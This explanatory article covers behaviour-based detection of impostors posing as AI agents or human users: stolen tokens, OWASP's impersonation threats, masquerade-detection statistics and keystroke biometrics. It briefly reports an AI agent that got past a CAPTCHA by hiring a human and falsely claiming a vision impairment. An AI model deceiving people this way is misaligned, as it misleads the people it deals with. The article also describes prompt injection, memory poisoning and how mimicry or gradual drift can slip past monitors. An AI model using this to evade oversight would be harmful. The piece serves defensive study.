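# Detecting impersonation of AI agents and human users from their behaviour

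## What does impersonation mean when people and AI agents share the same systems?

Behaviour-based impersonation detection is a branch of computer security that looks for impostors, meaning people or programs that act under an identity that is not their own. It compares what an account does now with a record of what it did before. The methods were developed for human users, but they now also have to cover AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser or a company's software.

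A company's HR department might run an AI agent that sets up accounts for new staff. The agent needs access to the staff directory and the email system at all hours, so an administrator gives it a token that stays valid for months. A token is a string that a system issues after login or approval, and whoever holds it can act without logging in again. If someone leaves a copy in a cloud storage folder with the wrong access settings, an outsider who finds it can create staff accounts from a laptop anywhere, without guessing a password or breaking any encryption. The directory will log each account as the HR agent's work.

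This hypothetical case combines two scenarios from *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to AI agents from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In one, an attacker compromises an HR onboarding agent and uses its permissions to create fraudulent accounts. In the other, an attacker takes a long-lived token from misconfigured cloud storage and keeps access until someone revokes or replaces it. OWASP notes that a thief with the token bypasses the agent's conversational interface and its guardrails. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests does not help, because the thief does not go through the model.

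### What a login or a signature proves

A credential is a secret or key, such as a password or token, that a system accepts as proof of identity. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as a process in which a claimant "proves possession and control" of something bound to an account. Inferring that the possessor is also the rightful owner is sound only while nobody else has the secret. NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, the guideline that the glossary accompanies, aims to establish that a claimant is a subscriber whom the system has authenticated before. The HR token would pass such a check when the outsider used it, just as it did when the agent used it.

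How long the damage lasts depends on the kind of secret. NIST separates short-term secrets, which are useful to an attacker only for a limited time, from long-term ones, which let an attacker impersonate the owner until someone resets them by hand. The HR token behaves like a long-term secret. Token weaknesses are common enough that NIST has drafted separate guidance, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid). The draft treats poor protection, validation and revocation of tokens as a serious and continuing risk, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

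Cryptographic signatures do better. The sender signs a message with a private key, and the recipient checks it with the matching public key. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. But NIST notes that signatures alone don't protect against replay, where an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again. Protocols deal with this by adding a value that never repeats. The check also doesn't show whether the key has been copied, because a copied key produces equally valid signatures.

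An AI agent's signing key normally sits in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. A valid signature therefore shows that the harness, or someone who copied its key, signed the request, but not which model composed it or whose instructions the model was following.

Some of the usual checks on human users also work badly for agents. A login can require a button press as evidence that a person is present and means to log in. Behavioural biometrics can measure typing rhythm or mouse movement. An agent that calls a company's software directly has no button to press and no typing rhythm. OWASP recommends multi-factor authentication for high-privilege AI accounts, but does not explain what an agent should use as the additional factor. NIST treats the matter as unsettled. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent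 Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked the public what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

### Delegated access

The HR agent has its own identity. Many other agents use delegated access, which means they act with a user's permissions. For example, an assistant might read its owner's mail and book meetings in the owner's calendar. Each such action legitimately involves both the user and the agent, and a system can record this in two ways.

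Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one security token for another, provide for both. Somewhat confusingly, the standard's name for one of them is "impersonation", and it means something permitted. In the words of a draft by Jones, "when A is impersonating B, A is B". The receiving system sees only B. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity and acts as B's representative, and the token typically carries information about both. (Elsewhere in this account, impersonation means the unauthorised kind.)

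Impersonation is harder to detect when an AI assistant's token names only the employee it works for. If that employee's account opens 400 files at three in the morning, the defender cannot tell from the log whether the assistant is preparing a report or a thief is copying documents. Any behavioural profile, a statistical record of how the account normally acts, will also mix the employee's habits with the assistant's. If the token names both the employee and the assistant, the defender can keep a separate profile for each. Booth and colleagues list distinguishing agent identities from human ones in access systems as one of the project's aims, and they list how to handle "on behalf of" access as an open question.

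Agents that share credentials are also hard to tell apart. OWASP notes in AIVSS, its scoring system for the risks of AI agents, that agents often share service accounts or keys for convenience, so compromising one agent in effect compromises every other agent with the same identity. Sharing also combines several agents' work in one record, where an extra participant is harder for the defender to notice.

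### OWASP's threat T9

OWASP gathers these problems under threat T9, "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation", to which the December 2025 version of the catalogue joins "Agent Identity Compromise". The definition covers attackers who exploit authentication to pose as AI agents or as users. It expressly includes the theft of a formal, persistent agent identity, with Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as the example. Six scenarios illustrate it:

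- User impersonation: hidden instructions lead an agent with email privileges to send malicious messages in a legitimate user's name.
- Agent identity spoofing: an attacker compromises the HR onboarding agent and creates fraudulent accounts under cover of normal activity.
- Behavioural mimicry: a rogue agent copies the interaction style and decisions of a legitimate one, and other parts of the system trust it.
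- Cross-platform spoofing: a malicious agent changes its identity to suit each platform's checks, or exploits privileges inherited within outside tools such as GitHub.
- Incriminating another user: an attacker performs sensitive actions under someone else's identity, so that the blame falls there.
- Persistent takeover: an attacker uses an agent's stolen long-lived token across several company services.

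The recommended defences include the standard practices of validating identities, giving each agent the least access it needs, and monitoring continuously for impersonation. A less common recommendation is to use "behavioral profiling, involving a second model" to detect deviations in an agent's activity that may indicate spoofing. The second model would act as a monitor, watching the agent's activity and judging it without taking part in the task.

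OWASP says little more on the subject than that one sentence. It does not specify whether the second model should be a language model or a simple statistical classifier, what activity it should see, how long it should observe an agent before judging it, or how large a deviation should raise an alert. A later checklist recommends "identity deviation monitoring", which flags an agent whose behaviour does not match its historical activity, and comparing login attempts with past access logs, but it gives no design for either. The catalogue also cites no experiment in which such a monitor caught an impostor, and no error rates. These gaps are perhaps understandable because the catalogue has to cover sixteen other threats, but the advice should be treated as a hypothesis about what might work.

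The catalogue's own scenarios give some reason to doubt behavioural profiling as a defence. Behavioural mimicry fakes the kind of evidence that a profile relies on, and OWASP lists the attack and the defence under the same threat without discussing how well the defence would work against it. Profiling also assumes that an agent has settled habits. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can restrict an agent to the access it needs when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the agent's owner cannot predict what it will need to do, a monitor may have trouble recognising actions that are out of character for it.

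### Five cases

OWASP's scenarios mix different kinds of false identity, and evidence that exposes one kind may not help detect another, so it helps to sort impersonation by what is false.

- A stolen human account. Someone other than the owner uses an employee's or customer's password or token. The account has a history, so the defender can compare present conduct with the owner's past conduct. The thief need not be human: in one AIVSS scenario, a compromised agent inside a company uses stolen session tokens and learned writing styles to message staff as a senior colleague.
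- A stolen agent identity. This is the HR case. There is again a history to compare with, but it is the history of a program, and the impostor may be a person at a keyboard, a script or another agent.
- A program posing as a person. A website often has no history for a new visitor, and what it wants to know is whether there is a human there at all. OWASP recounts the case of an AI agent that got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, by hiring a human to solve it and falsely claiming a vision impairment.
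- A person or script posing as an agent. Some systems give known agents access that they deny to strangers, which makes an agent's name worth borrowing. AIVSS describes software with forged credentials that joins a company's internal agents as a supposed new arrival. On the open web the false claim may be no more than a name in a request, which a signature can expose if the genuine agent signs its traffic.
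- A different model behind an agent's name. The account, the token and perhaps the operator are all genuine, but another model now does the work. An operator might substitute a cheaper model to save money. An attacker might do it for sabotage: in another AIVSS scenario, someone downloads the model behind a city's traffic enforcement system from an exposed registry, alters it and puts it back, and the city's software loads the altered version as though nothing had changed.

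Ordinary credentials help least with detecting a substituted model, because they identify an account or a piece of software rather than the model. OWASP noted in December 2025 that cryptographic attestation for language models did not yet exist. A customer who suspects a substitution has to rely on other evidence, such as control of the hosting or the model's observable behaviour.

The cases can overlap. An AI agent that logs in to a shop with a customer's stolen password is posing both as that customer and as a human. The shop might catch it by noticing that it does not behave like that customer, or that it does not behave like any human.

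### The right agent with the wrong instructions

Prompt injection differs from impersonation but looks very similar from outside. An attacker plants text in an email, web page or document, and an agent that reads the text treats it as an instruction. The agent may then export customer records or send fraudulent mail. Its behaviour is wrong, but its identity is genuine, its token has not been stolen, and its user did grant it access.

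OWASP does not consistently distinguish the two. Its first T9 scenario, involving malicious emails, is a prompt injection, and so is its T9 example for office assistants, in which planted instructions lead an assistant to corrupt customer records under its user's identity. Filing them under T9 is understandable, since the log will attribute to the user actions the user never requested. But OWASP also has separate entries for such attacks, T2 on the misuse of tools and T6 on the manipulation of goals, and the T6 entry recommends having another model check the agent for significant departures from its goals. A second model could therefore have two different jobs, detecting that someone else is posing as the agent and detecting that someone has misled the real agent.

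Other taxonomies separate hijacking an agent from abusing an identity more sharply. Booth and colleagues put their questions on prompt injection under a different heading from those on identification and authentication. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Identity & Privilege Abuse" as separate entries. The announcement gives EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data, as an example of goal hijacking. For identity abuse, it mentions leaked credentials but names no incident.

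Revoking the HR agent's token shuts out the thief but does little about a planted instruction, because the agent will get a new token and may read the same poisoned document again. Planted instructions also appear to be the more common problem. Help Net Security's article on OWASP's 2026 review of documented incidents is headlined *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. If that is right, strange behaviour from an agent's account will more often come from a misled agent than from an impostor, so a monitor that detects strange behaviour has not established that anyone is impersonating the agent.

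### Measuring a detector

Claims about detectors are made in several units, which are not interchangeable. As an invented example, suppose a monitor examines 1,000 sessions and impostors ran 20 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of impostors that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real impostors, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. So about three in four alerts concern a legitimate user or agent, even though the false alarm rate is only 5%.

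The F1 score combines precision and detection rate into a number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate), so it is low if either of them is low. This monitor's F1 score is about 0.38. The formula does not use the false alarm rate directly. Both precision and F1 change with the proportion of impostors in the test, so a score from a test with many impostors may not apply to a company with few.

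All these figures are for one alert threshold. Most detectors produce an anomaly score, which measures how far behaviour departs from the profile, and someone has to choose the score above which the detector raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more impostors but also flags more legitimate users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors missed equals the share of legitimate sessions flagged. If a lower threshold made this monitor miss 2 of the 20 impostors and flag 98 of the 980 legitimate sessions, both shares would be 10%, so its equal error rate would be 10%. Researchers like this measure because it lets them compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. That threshold may still be a poor choice in practice, since 98 of this monitor's 116 alerts would be false.

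## How is a profile of normal behaviour built, and when does a deviation raise an alert?

An anomaly score requires a record of past behaviour and a rule for comparing new behaviour with it. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), the classic statement of this approach, Dorothy Denning proposed that a security system should build a statistical profile of each user from the audit records that a computer writes for each action, and report activity that departs from the profile. She hypothesised that people who exploit a system use it abnormally. For example, someone with a stolen password might log in at an unusual hour and browse directories instead of editing and compiling programs as the account's owner normally does.

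Comparing behaviour with a profile of what is normal is called anomaly detection. The main alternative, signature detection, searches for patterns from earlier attacks. It works well against known attacks, but a thief who reads payroll records with a valid token may not match any signature.

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested anomaly detection in an experiment that later researchers have repeated many times. They recorded the first 15,000 commands of each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system that people can control by typing commands. They picked 50 users at random as victims and used the other 20 as impostors, inserting stretches of their commands into the victims' records. The investigators who ran the detectors did not know how many insertions there were or where they were. *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*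 (2023) still described the dataset as a widely recognised benchmark.

### Choosing events and collecting a clean history

The defender first has to decide which events to count. Schonlau and colleagues used only the name of each command. To protect users' privacy, they left out its arguments, such as the name of the file it opened, so a user who reads a shopping list looks the same in their data as one who reads a password file with the same command.

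The order of events can matter as much as which events occur. One impostor, whose commands were inserted into a victim's command history, kept repeating the same three commands. The victim had used all three before, but had never run the second right after the first, or the third right after the second. Detectors based on rare commands or repetitiveness gave this sequence low anomaly scores, while those that tracked transitions between consecutive commands gave it high scores.

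For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a command is a tool call, which the model outputs to have the harness do something such as look up a payroll record. (A person's typing rhythm and mouse movements can also be profiled separately.) A defender could log only the tool's name, or also the record it touched, the time and the preceding call. More detail separates users better but needs more history. If an agent has four possible actions, the defender has to estimate four probabilities for single actions, 16 for steps from one action to the next and 256 for sequences of four.

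The history must also be free of impostor activity, because the profile would count that activity as normal. Schonlau and colleagues trained on each user's first 5,000 commands, which they believed contained no impostors. A company that starts monitoring an agent after it has been running for months has less reason to believe that the agent's history is free of them.

### From counts to a score

Suppose the HR agent's log contains 1,000 past actions: 700 calendar reads, 250 payroll reads, 49 directory reads and one read of a code repository. (All the figures for this agent are invented.) Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the probability of that action, and the negative logarithm of the probability measures how surprising the action is.

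| Action | Probability | Surprise (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Payroll | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Directory | 0.049 | 3.02 |
| Code repository | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The logarithms here are natural ones. A simple anomaly score for a session of n actions is the average surprise:

score = −(1/n) × [log p(action 1) + … + log p(action n)]

A session with three calendar reads and one payroll read has a surprise score of about 0.61, while one with a calendar read, a directory read and two repository reads scores about 4.30. The agent's long-run average is 0.75, so the first session is a little more predictable than usual and the second scores nearly six times the average.

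An action that the agent has never taken would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprise, so a single new action would always raise an alert. Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, avoided this by adding a small pseudocount, α, to every count:

p(action) = (count + α) / (length of history + α × number of distinct actions)

The pseudocount α was set to 0.01. With that value, a fifth kind of action that never appears in the HR agent's history would have a surprise of about 11.5. With α = 1, its surprise would be only 6.9, about the same as a repository read. The pseudocount therefore largely determines how a detector treats actions it has not seen before, and AI agents produce many of them.

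Averaging makes short and long sessions comparable, but it can hide an unusual volume of activity or a single rare action. Ten thousand calendar reads in a row would score 0.36, which is better than a normal session, even though that volume might be unprecedented for the account. One repository read among 99 calendar reads would score only 0.42. A defender can compensate by scoring the volume of activity and the rarest single action separately.

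Other methods measure much the same thing in different ways. A Markov model uses the probability of each action given the previous one, rather than the action's overall probability. The compression method in *Computer Intrusion* appends new commands to the user's history and counts how many bytes they add to the compressed version. Compression programs give frequent patterns short codes, so familiar behaviour adds fewer bytes.

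### Adding a model of the impostor

A high score shows only that the activity would be unusual for the owner, and it may be unusual for an impostor too. The likelihood ratio accounts for this by dividing the probability of the session under a model of the impostor by its probability under the owner's profile.

The simplest impostor model is uniform, meaning that an impostor picks each of the four actions with probability 0.25. Under this model, the session with three calendar reads and one payroll read is about 22 times more likely to come from the agent than from an impostor. The session with two repository reads is about 114,000 times more likely to come from an impostor.

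The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the session, is the surprise score minus 1.39. A uniform impostor model therefore ranks sessions exactly as the surprise score does and adds only a natural zero point, where the evidence favours neither side.

A more specific model of the thief can change the ranking. Four payroll reads in a row are equally likely under the agent's profile and the uniform model, so they aren't evidence either way. If the defender instead expects a thief who reads payroll 70% of the time, the same four reads are about 61 times as likely under the thief model as under the agent's profile. The specific model helps if the defender has guessed the thief's interests correctly, but it could hide a thief who wants something else.

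Researchers using the Unix data mostly built their impostor model from the other users' commands. Maxion and Townsend, for example, used a Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the probabilities of individual commands as if they were independent. They built one profile from the user's commands and another from those of the other 49 users, and compared the two.

Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, in *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, object that pooling users' data in this way raises privacy problems and requires retraining whenever people join or leave. They prefer to train on the owner's data alone, and cite an experiment by Wang and Stolfo in which this worked about as well. This seems more practical for a company that adds and removes agents every week.

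### Setting the threshold

If the HR agent's profile is exactly right, the false alarm rate is the sum of the profile's probabilities for all four-action sessions that score above the threshold. The detection rate is the sum over the same sessions, using probabilities from the uniform impostor model.

| Alert when the score exceeds | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 87.5% | 4.6% |
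| 2.5 | 64% | 0.13% |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 removes 97% of the false alarms but loses about a quarter of the detections. The better choice depends on how much work it takes to investigate an alert and how much harm a missed impostor can do.

Real profiles are estimates, so defenders usually set thresholds from past scores. For one of their methods, Schonlau and colleagues repeatedly built profiles from 4,000 of the training commands and scored the other 1,000. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores, which should flag about 1% of legitimate activity. Another method used the mean plus three standard deviations as its threshold.

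The investigators aimed for a 1% false alarm rate with four of their six methods, but none achieved it. The actual rates ran from 1.4% to 6.7%. The method with the 6.7% rate used the natural zero point as its average threshold. That choice makes sense when impostors are as common as legitimate users, but fewer than 5% of the test blocks came from impostors.

### Results on the Unix data

Each detector classified blocks of 100 commands. The first six rows below come from Schonlau and colleagues, the two plain Naive Bayes rows from Maxion and Townsend, and the last three from the comparison by Ben Salem and colleagues.

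| Method | What it compares | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to the user and rare among others | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Steps from one command to the next | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Dependence on the previous ten commands | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | Extra bytes needed to store the new commands | 34.2% | 5.0% |
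| Sequence-Match | Similarity to past ten-command sequences | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| IPAM | Success at predicting the next command | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Naive Bayes, fixed profile | Command frequencies | 66.2% | 4.6% |
| Naive Bayes, updated profile | Command frequencies | 61.5% | 1.3% |
| Semi-global alignment | Matching stretches of commands | 75.8% | 7.7% |
| Eigen co-occurrence matrix | Commands that occur near each other | 72.0% | 2.5% |
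| Naive Bayes with EM | Command frequencies, with revised scores | 75.0% | 1.3% |

Each row describes one threshold, so a higher detection rate alone does not show that a method is better. Still, detection clearly improved, from roughly 40% to 75% at a false alarm rate of about 1.3%. However, the last method can revise an earlier block's score after later blocks arrive, which is less useful to a defender who has to act at once.

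All these detectors are slow to catch intruders. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, most of the six original methods caught only 15% to 30% of intrusions after the first 100 commands, and about 40% to 50% after 1,000. Maxion and Townsend thought a serious impostor would probably finish in far fewer than 100 commands. In a preliminary test with blocks of ten commands, their classifier detected 50.4% at a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

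The averages also hide large differences between users. Maxion and Townsend ran a second experiment in which they tested each user's profile against commands from all 49 others. The most successful impostor got 67% of its blocks past the detectors. Users whose habits were close to the average were the easiest to impersonate. No impostor got a block past User 30's profile, because three commands made up 99.6% of that user's training data. One of the three belongs to a tool for distributing files between machines, so most of User 30's activity may have been automated.

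It is uncertain how well the results apply to real intruders, because the impostors in the data were ordinary users doing their own work. Schonlau and colleagues regarded this as a worst case for detection, since a real intruder would probably do something more unusual. Maxion and Townsend agreed that the commands were a poor model of real attacks, but noted that real examples were generally unavailable.

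Choosing events that reflect the impostor's purpose may work better. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* models how people search for information, and reports detecting every impostor in its test with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. It used a different test, so its results can't be ranked with the earlier ones. Elmasry, Akbulut and Zaim applied neural networks to the problem in *Deep Learning Approaches for Predictive Masquerade Detection*, and still called high accuracy with few false alarms "a big challenge".

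### Keeping the profile current

Maxion and Townsend traced most of the false alarms in their second experiment to drift, a change in users' behaviour after the detector had learned their profiles. Four users accounted for 60% of the false alarms. One of them had begun to use commands in patterns absent from the training data.

Adding new activity to the profile keeps it current as the user's behaviour changes. In the main experiment, this reduced the Naive Bayes classifier's false alarm rate from 4.6% to 1.3%, while its detection rate fell only from 66.2% to 61.5%. Old activity can also be given less weight. The one-step Markov method halved the weight of its data every 5,000 commands, so a habit gradually disappears from the profile after the user drops it. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) describes Sen's later proposal to handle drift in the same data by weighting observations when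 updating Naive Bayes.

Updating a profile is risky because an undetected impostor's behaviour can be added to it. To reduce this risk, the one-step Markov method added a block only if that block and the ones on either side had raised no alarm. The uniqueness method used a stricter threshold for updating than for raising alarms, so a block that raised no alarm could still be left out of the profile.

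Updating a profile only with low-scoring activity narrows the range of behaviour it treats as normal each time. Thresholds calculated from that activity also fall, so ordinary variation is eventually flagged as an intrusion. Schonlau and colleagues found this effect so severe for the compression method that the method performed better without updating.

If a profile is updated over time, an attacker may teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary, a problem of anomaly detection listed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). Slower updates make this harder but produce more false alarms when legitimate work changes. Comparing the current profile with an older, reviewed copy would help to show a gradual shift, though somebody would still have to judge whether the shift was legitimate.

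### When impostors are rare

Impostors supplied 231 of the 5,000 test blocks in the Unix experiment. Naive Bayes with updating would have produced about 142 correct alerts and 62 false ones, a precision of 70%. If impostors were far rarer, as a company would hope, precision would be lower at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 belong to impostors, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, better than any result in the table above. The base rate, the share of sessions that belong to impostors, is 1 in 10,000.

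- Correct alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Precision: 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

If 100 of a company's 1,000,000 sessions involve an impostor, and its monitor catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of legitimate sessions, fewer than one alert in 100 concerns an impostor. Catching all 100 would barely help, since only 0.99% of alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct with 95 impostors caught, the monitor could raise only 95 false alarms among the 999,900 legitimate sessions. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.0095%, or about 1/105 of the current rate.

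Axelsson made this argument with different numbers. He considered a small installation that wrote 1,000,000 audit records and suffered two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. He calculated that with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if detection were perfect, and 58% if the detection rate were a more realistic 70%. The anomaly detectors whose published results he examined had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

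Axelsson also doubted that staff would keep reading the alerts. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A monitor with a precision of 1% could therefore do worse than its detection rate implies, because staff may dismiss the 95 correct alerts along with the false ones.

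The odds that a session belongs to an impostor equal the odds before seeing the evidence, here about 1 to 10,000, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An alert from this monitor has a ratio of 95 (95% divided by 1%), so a flagged session is still very unlikely to be an impostor's. The HR session with two repository reads had a ratio of 114,000. If both models behind that figure were correct, the probability that the session belonged to an impostor would be about 92%. A defender with few investigators should therefore rank sessions by strength of evidence rather than treat all alerts alike.

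Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alert or ignoring them all. If the monitor judged each session twice, independently, and staff responded only when both judgements raised an alert, precision in the example would rise from 0.94% to 47%. But false alarms are not independent. Schonlau and colleagues found that they often came in long runs, as would be expected when a user starts a new project. A second alert of the same kind then adds little, and evidence from another source, such as the network address, would be more useful.

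The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor judges sessions or accounts. Axelsson acknowledged that his scenario fits impostors less well than brief network attacks, since an impostor may leave traces in many more than ten records. Suppose the 1,000,000 sessions come from 10,000 accounts, and all the impostor sessions come from ten of them. If the monitor judged each account once, with the same error rates, it would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999. Precision would still be low, at about 9%, and impostors could keep working while the monitor gathered evidence.

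### Why AI agents are harder to profile

*Detecting Unusual Program Behavior* (Anderson, Lunt and colleagues, 1995) applied the statistical part of NIDES, an intrusion detection system from the research institute SRI, to programs rather than people. A conventional program is in some ways ideal for profiling because it follows fixed code. An AI agent with one narrow job may be almost as predictable and, like User 30, could be easier to recognise than any person.

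General-purpose agents are harder to profile because their behaviour changes with what users ask them to do. An assistant may summarise contracts in the morning and debug software in the afternoon. Each new task can introduce tools and sequences that aren't in the profile, and a detector with a small pseudocount will score them as extremely suspicious.

Even a narrow agent's behaviour can change abruptly, because an administrator can rewrite its instructions in a minute, whereas people tend to acquire new habits over days or weeks. For example, the company might hire many people at once and tell the HR agent to check the directory far more often. If directory reads rose from 4.9% to 50% of its actions, with 30% calendar reads and 20% payroll reads, its average score against the old profile would rise from 0.75 to 1.89. The average legitimate session would then exceed the lower of the two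 thresholds above.

A new version of the underlying model can also change which tools an agent tends to use and the order in which it calls them. The defender can record the versions of the model, instructions and tool list with each action, and start a new profile when any of them changes. This prevents false alarms caused by those changes, but an agent updated every two weeks never has more than two weeks of directly comparable behaviour.

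Many agents have little history. A company may create an agent for a single task and delete it an hour later. Some agents start each session with no memory of the last, so they develop no habits beyond what the model and the harness supply. Others keep memory between sessions, and what they have stored can change their behaviour in ways that the current instructions do not explain.

A profile might identify an assistant product well but an individual copy of it badly. If 500 employees use the same assistant, with the same model and nearly the same instructions, the 500 profiles may differ mainly in the work that the employees assign. An outsider who runs another copy with a stolen token would then already match most of the expected behaviour. Maxion and Townsend found a similar problem among their human users. Command sequences that many users shared, perhaps from scripts built into the system,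 made users harder to tell apart, and the amount of shared material explained 52% of the variation in how well users passed as one another.

A defender can pool the history of all copies of an agent, which solves the shortage of data for a new copy. Because the pooled profile describes how this kind of agent behaves, it can reveal a copy that behaves unlike the rest but not whether one copy has taken another's place.

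### Behavioural twins and mimicry

Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that detection from behaviour alone has a limit. They wanted to find AI agents that employees had installed on company computers without approval, and to distinguish them from ordinary software, rather than to detect impostors. They describe a running program using behavioural features, such as which processes it starts and when it connects to a network, and identity features, such as its name and the remote service it contacts.

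Two programs with different identities are behavioural twins if their behavioural features are the same. A detector that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so it must return the same verdict. If one twin is an AI agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the ordinary program. Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial, and it holds for any detector that uses only behaviour.

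They also built such twins and tried two behavioural rules on a test bench of 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads. The main rule flagged any script interpreter or similar runtime that held an encrypted web connection and also started a command shell. Both rules flagged every twin, while the researchers' own detector, which also checked whether the remote service was a known provider of language models, flagged none.

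Canale and Soulis note that their argument applies only to programs that are identical in every feature the detector uses. Real agents and automation scripts may differ in finer details, such as how a model's response arrives piece by piece, or the delay between the end of a response and the next command. A detector that measured those details might separate programs that the two simple rules could not, but they leave that test to future work. The argument therefore does not show that behavioural detection fails in practice.

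The same reasoning applies to a thief who uses the HR agent's token to make the same requests as the agent, in the same order and at the same pace. No score computed from those requests can distinguish the thief from the agent. Canale and Soulis recommend combining behaviour with identity, but this is harder when the thief has stolen the identity. The defender needs evidence that the thief did not get with the token, such as which machine sent the request or a key that never leaves that machine.

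An impostor may not need to imitate behaviour exactly. The user whose blocks passed 67% of the time in Maxion and Townsend's experiment was not imitating anyone. An impostor who does try to imitate an agent, as in OWASP's scenario of behavioural mimicry, only has to keep the deviation below the alert threshold, which is easier when the real agent's behaviour is less regular.

If a genuine agent is manipulated gradually, a profile that keeps updating may incorporate the changed behaviour as normal. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a malicious document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions, so there is little evidence on how often monitoring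 would detect them.

Mimicking an agent's normal behaviour limits what an impostor can do. Someone with a stolen HR token cannot copy the company's source code or create fifty administrator accounts without departing from the HR agent's profile. How much this protects the company depends on the agent's usual work. Reading payroll records is a quarter of what the HR agent does, so a thief who wants salary data can read it at the usual rate. The log will show ordinary payroll reads, but not where the data went next.

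## Can a person be told from an impostor using the same account?

If Anna, a payroll clerk, opens salary records all day, a thief with her password can do the same without leaving anything unusual in the log. But the thief will probably type, move the mouse and browse the web differently from Anna. Security researchers call recognising people by such habits behavioural biometrics.

The same recordings can be used for verification, identification and detecting automation. Verification checks whether the user is the account holder, Anna, by comparing the session with her own record. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) describes this as a 1:1 comparison. Identification determines who the user is by comparing the session with the records of everyone known to the system. Detecting automation means checking whether the user is a person at all,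 which requires no record of Anna. A human thief using Anna's account should fail verification but would pass a test for automation.

A system with a low error rate can produce many more false matches when it is used for identification rather than verification. Suppose a system wrongly matches the typing of two different people 1% of the time. If it verifies that the person using Anna's account is Anna, it lets through one impostor in 100. If it tries to identify an unknown typist by searching 10,000 employees, it returns about 100 wrong names.

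### Typing rhythm

Keystroke dynamics is the study of when keys go down and come up. The hold time runs from a key's press to its release, and the gap runs from one key press to the next. A verification system records these times while Anna enrols, then measures how far a new session departs from them. Here is an invented example for the first two letters of her name:

| Timing | Anna's average | Her usual variation | New session | Difference ÷ variation |
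|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" held down | 90 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms | 1.0 |
| "a" to "n" | 150 ms | 30 ms | 240 ms | 3.0 |
| "n" held down | 80 ms | 8 ms | 60 ms | 2.5 |

The anomaly score is the sum of the last column, 6.5. If "usual variation" means the average distance between Anna's past timings and their mean, her own sessions will score about 3, one point for each timing. Dividing by the variation makes a difference count for less when the timing is usually erratic, so the 20 ms difference in holding "n" adds almost as much to the score as the 90 ms difference in the gap.

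This method, the scaled Manhattan distance, did best in a 2009 experiment by Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion, who compared 14 detectors on the same data. They had 51 people type one ten-character password 400 times each, over eight sessions. Each detector learned from a person's first 200 attempts. It then had to distinguish that person's remaining attempts from the first five attempts by each of the other 50 people, who typed the correct password but had hardly practised it. The best equal error rate was 9.6%.

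A password has the same keys in the same order every time, but a monitor that runs after login has to work with whatever the user writes, such as email. *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics* (2020) attributes much of the difficulty of free text to the variety of things people do while typing. When Monrose and Rubin moved an early system from fixed to free text, its rate of correct classification fell from 90% to 23%.

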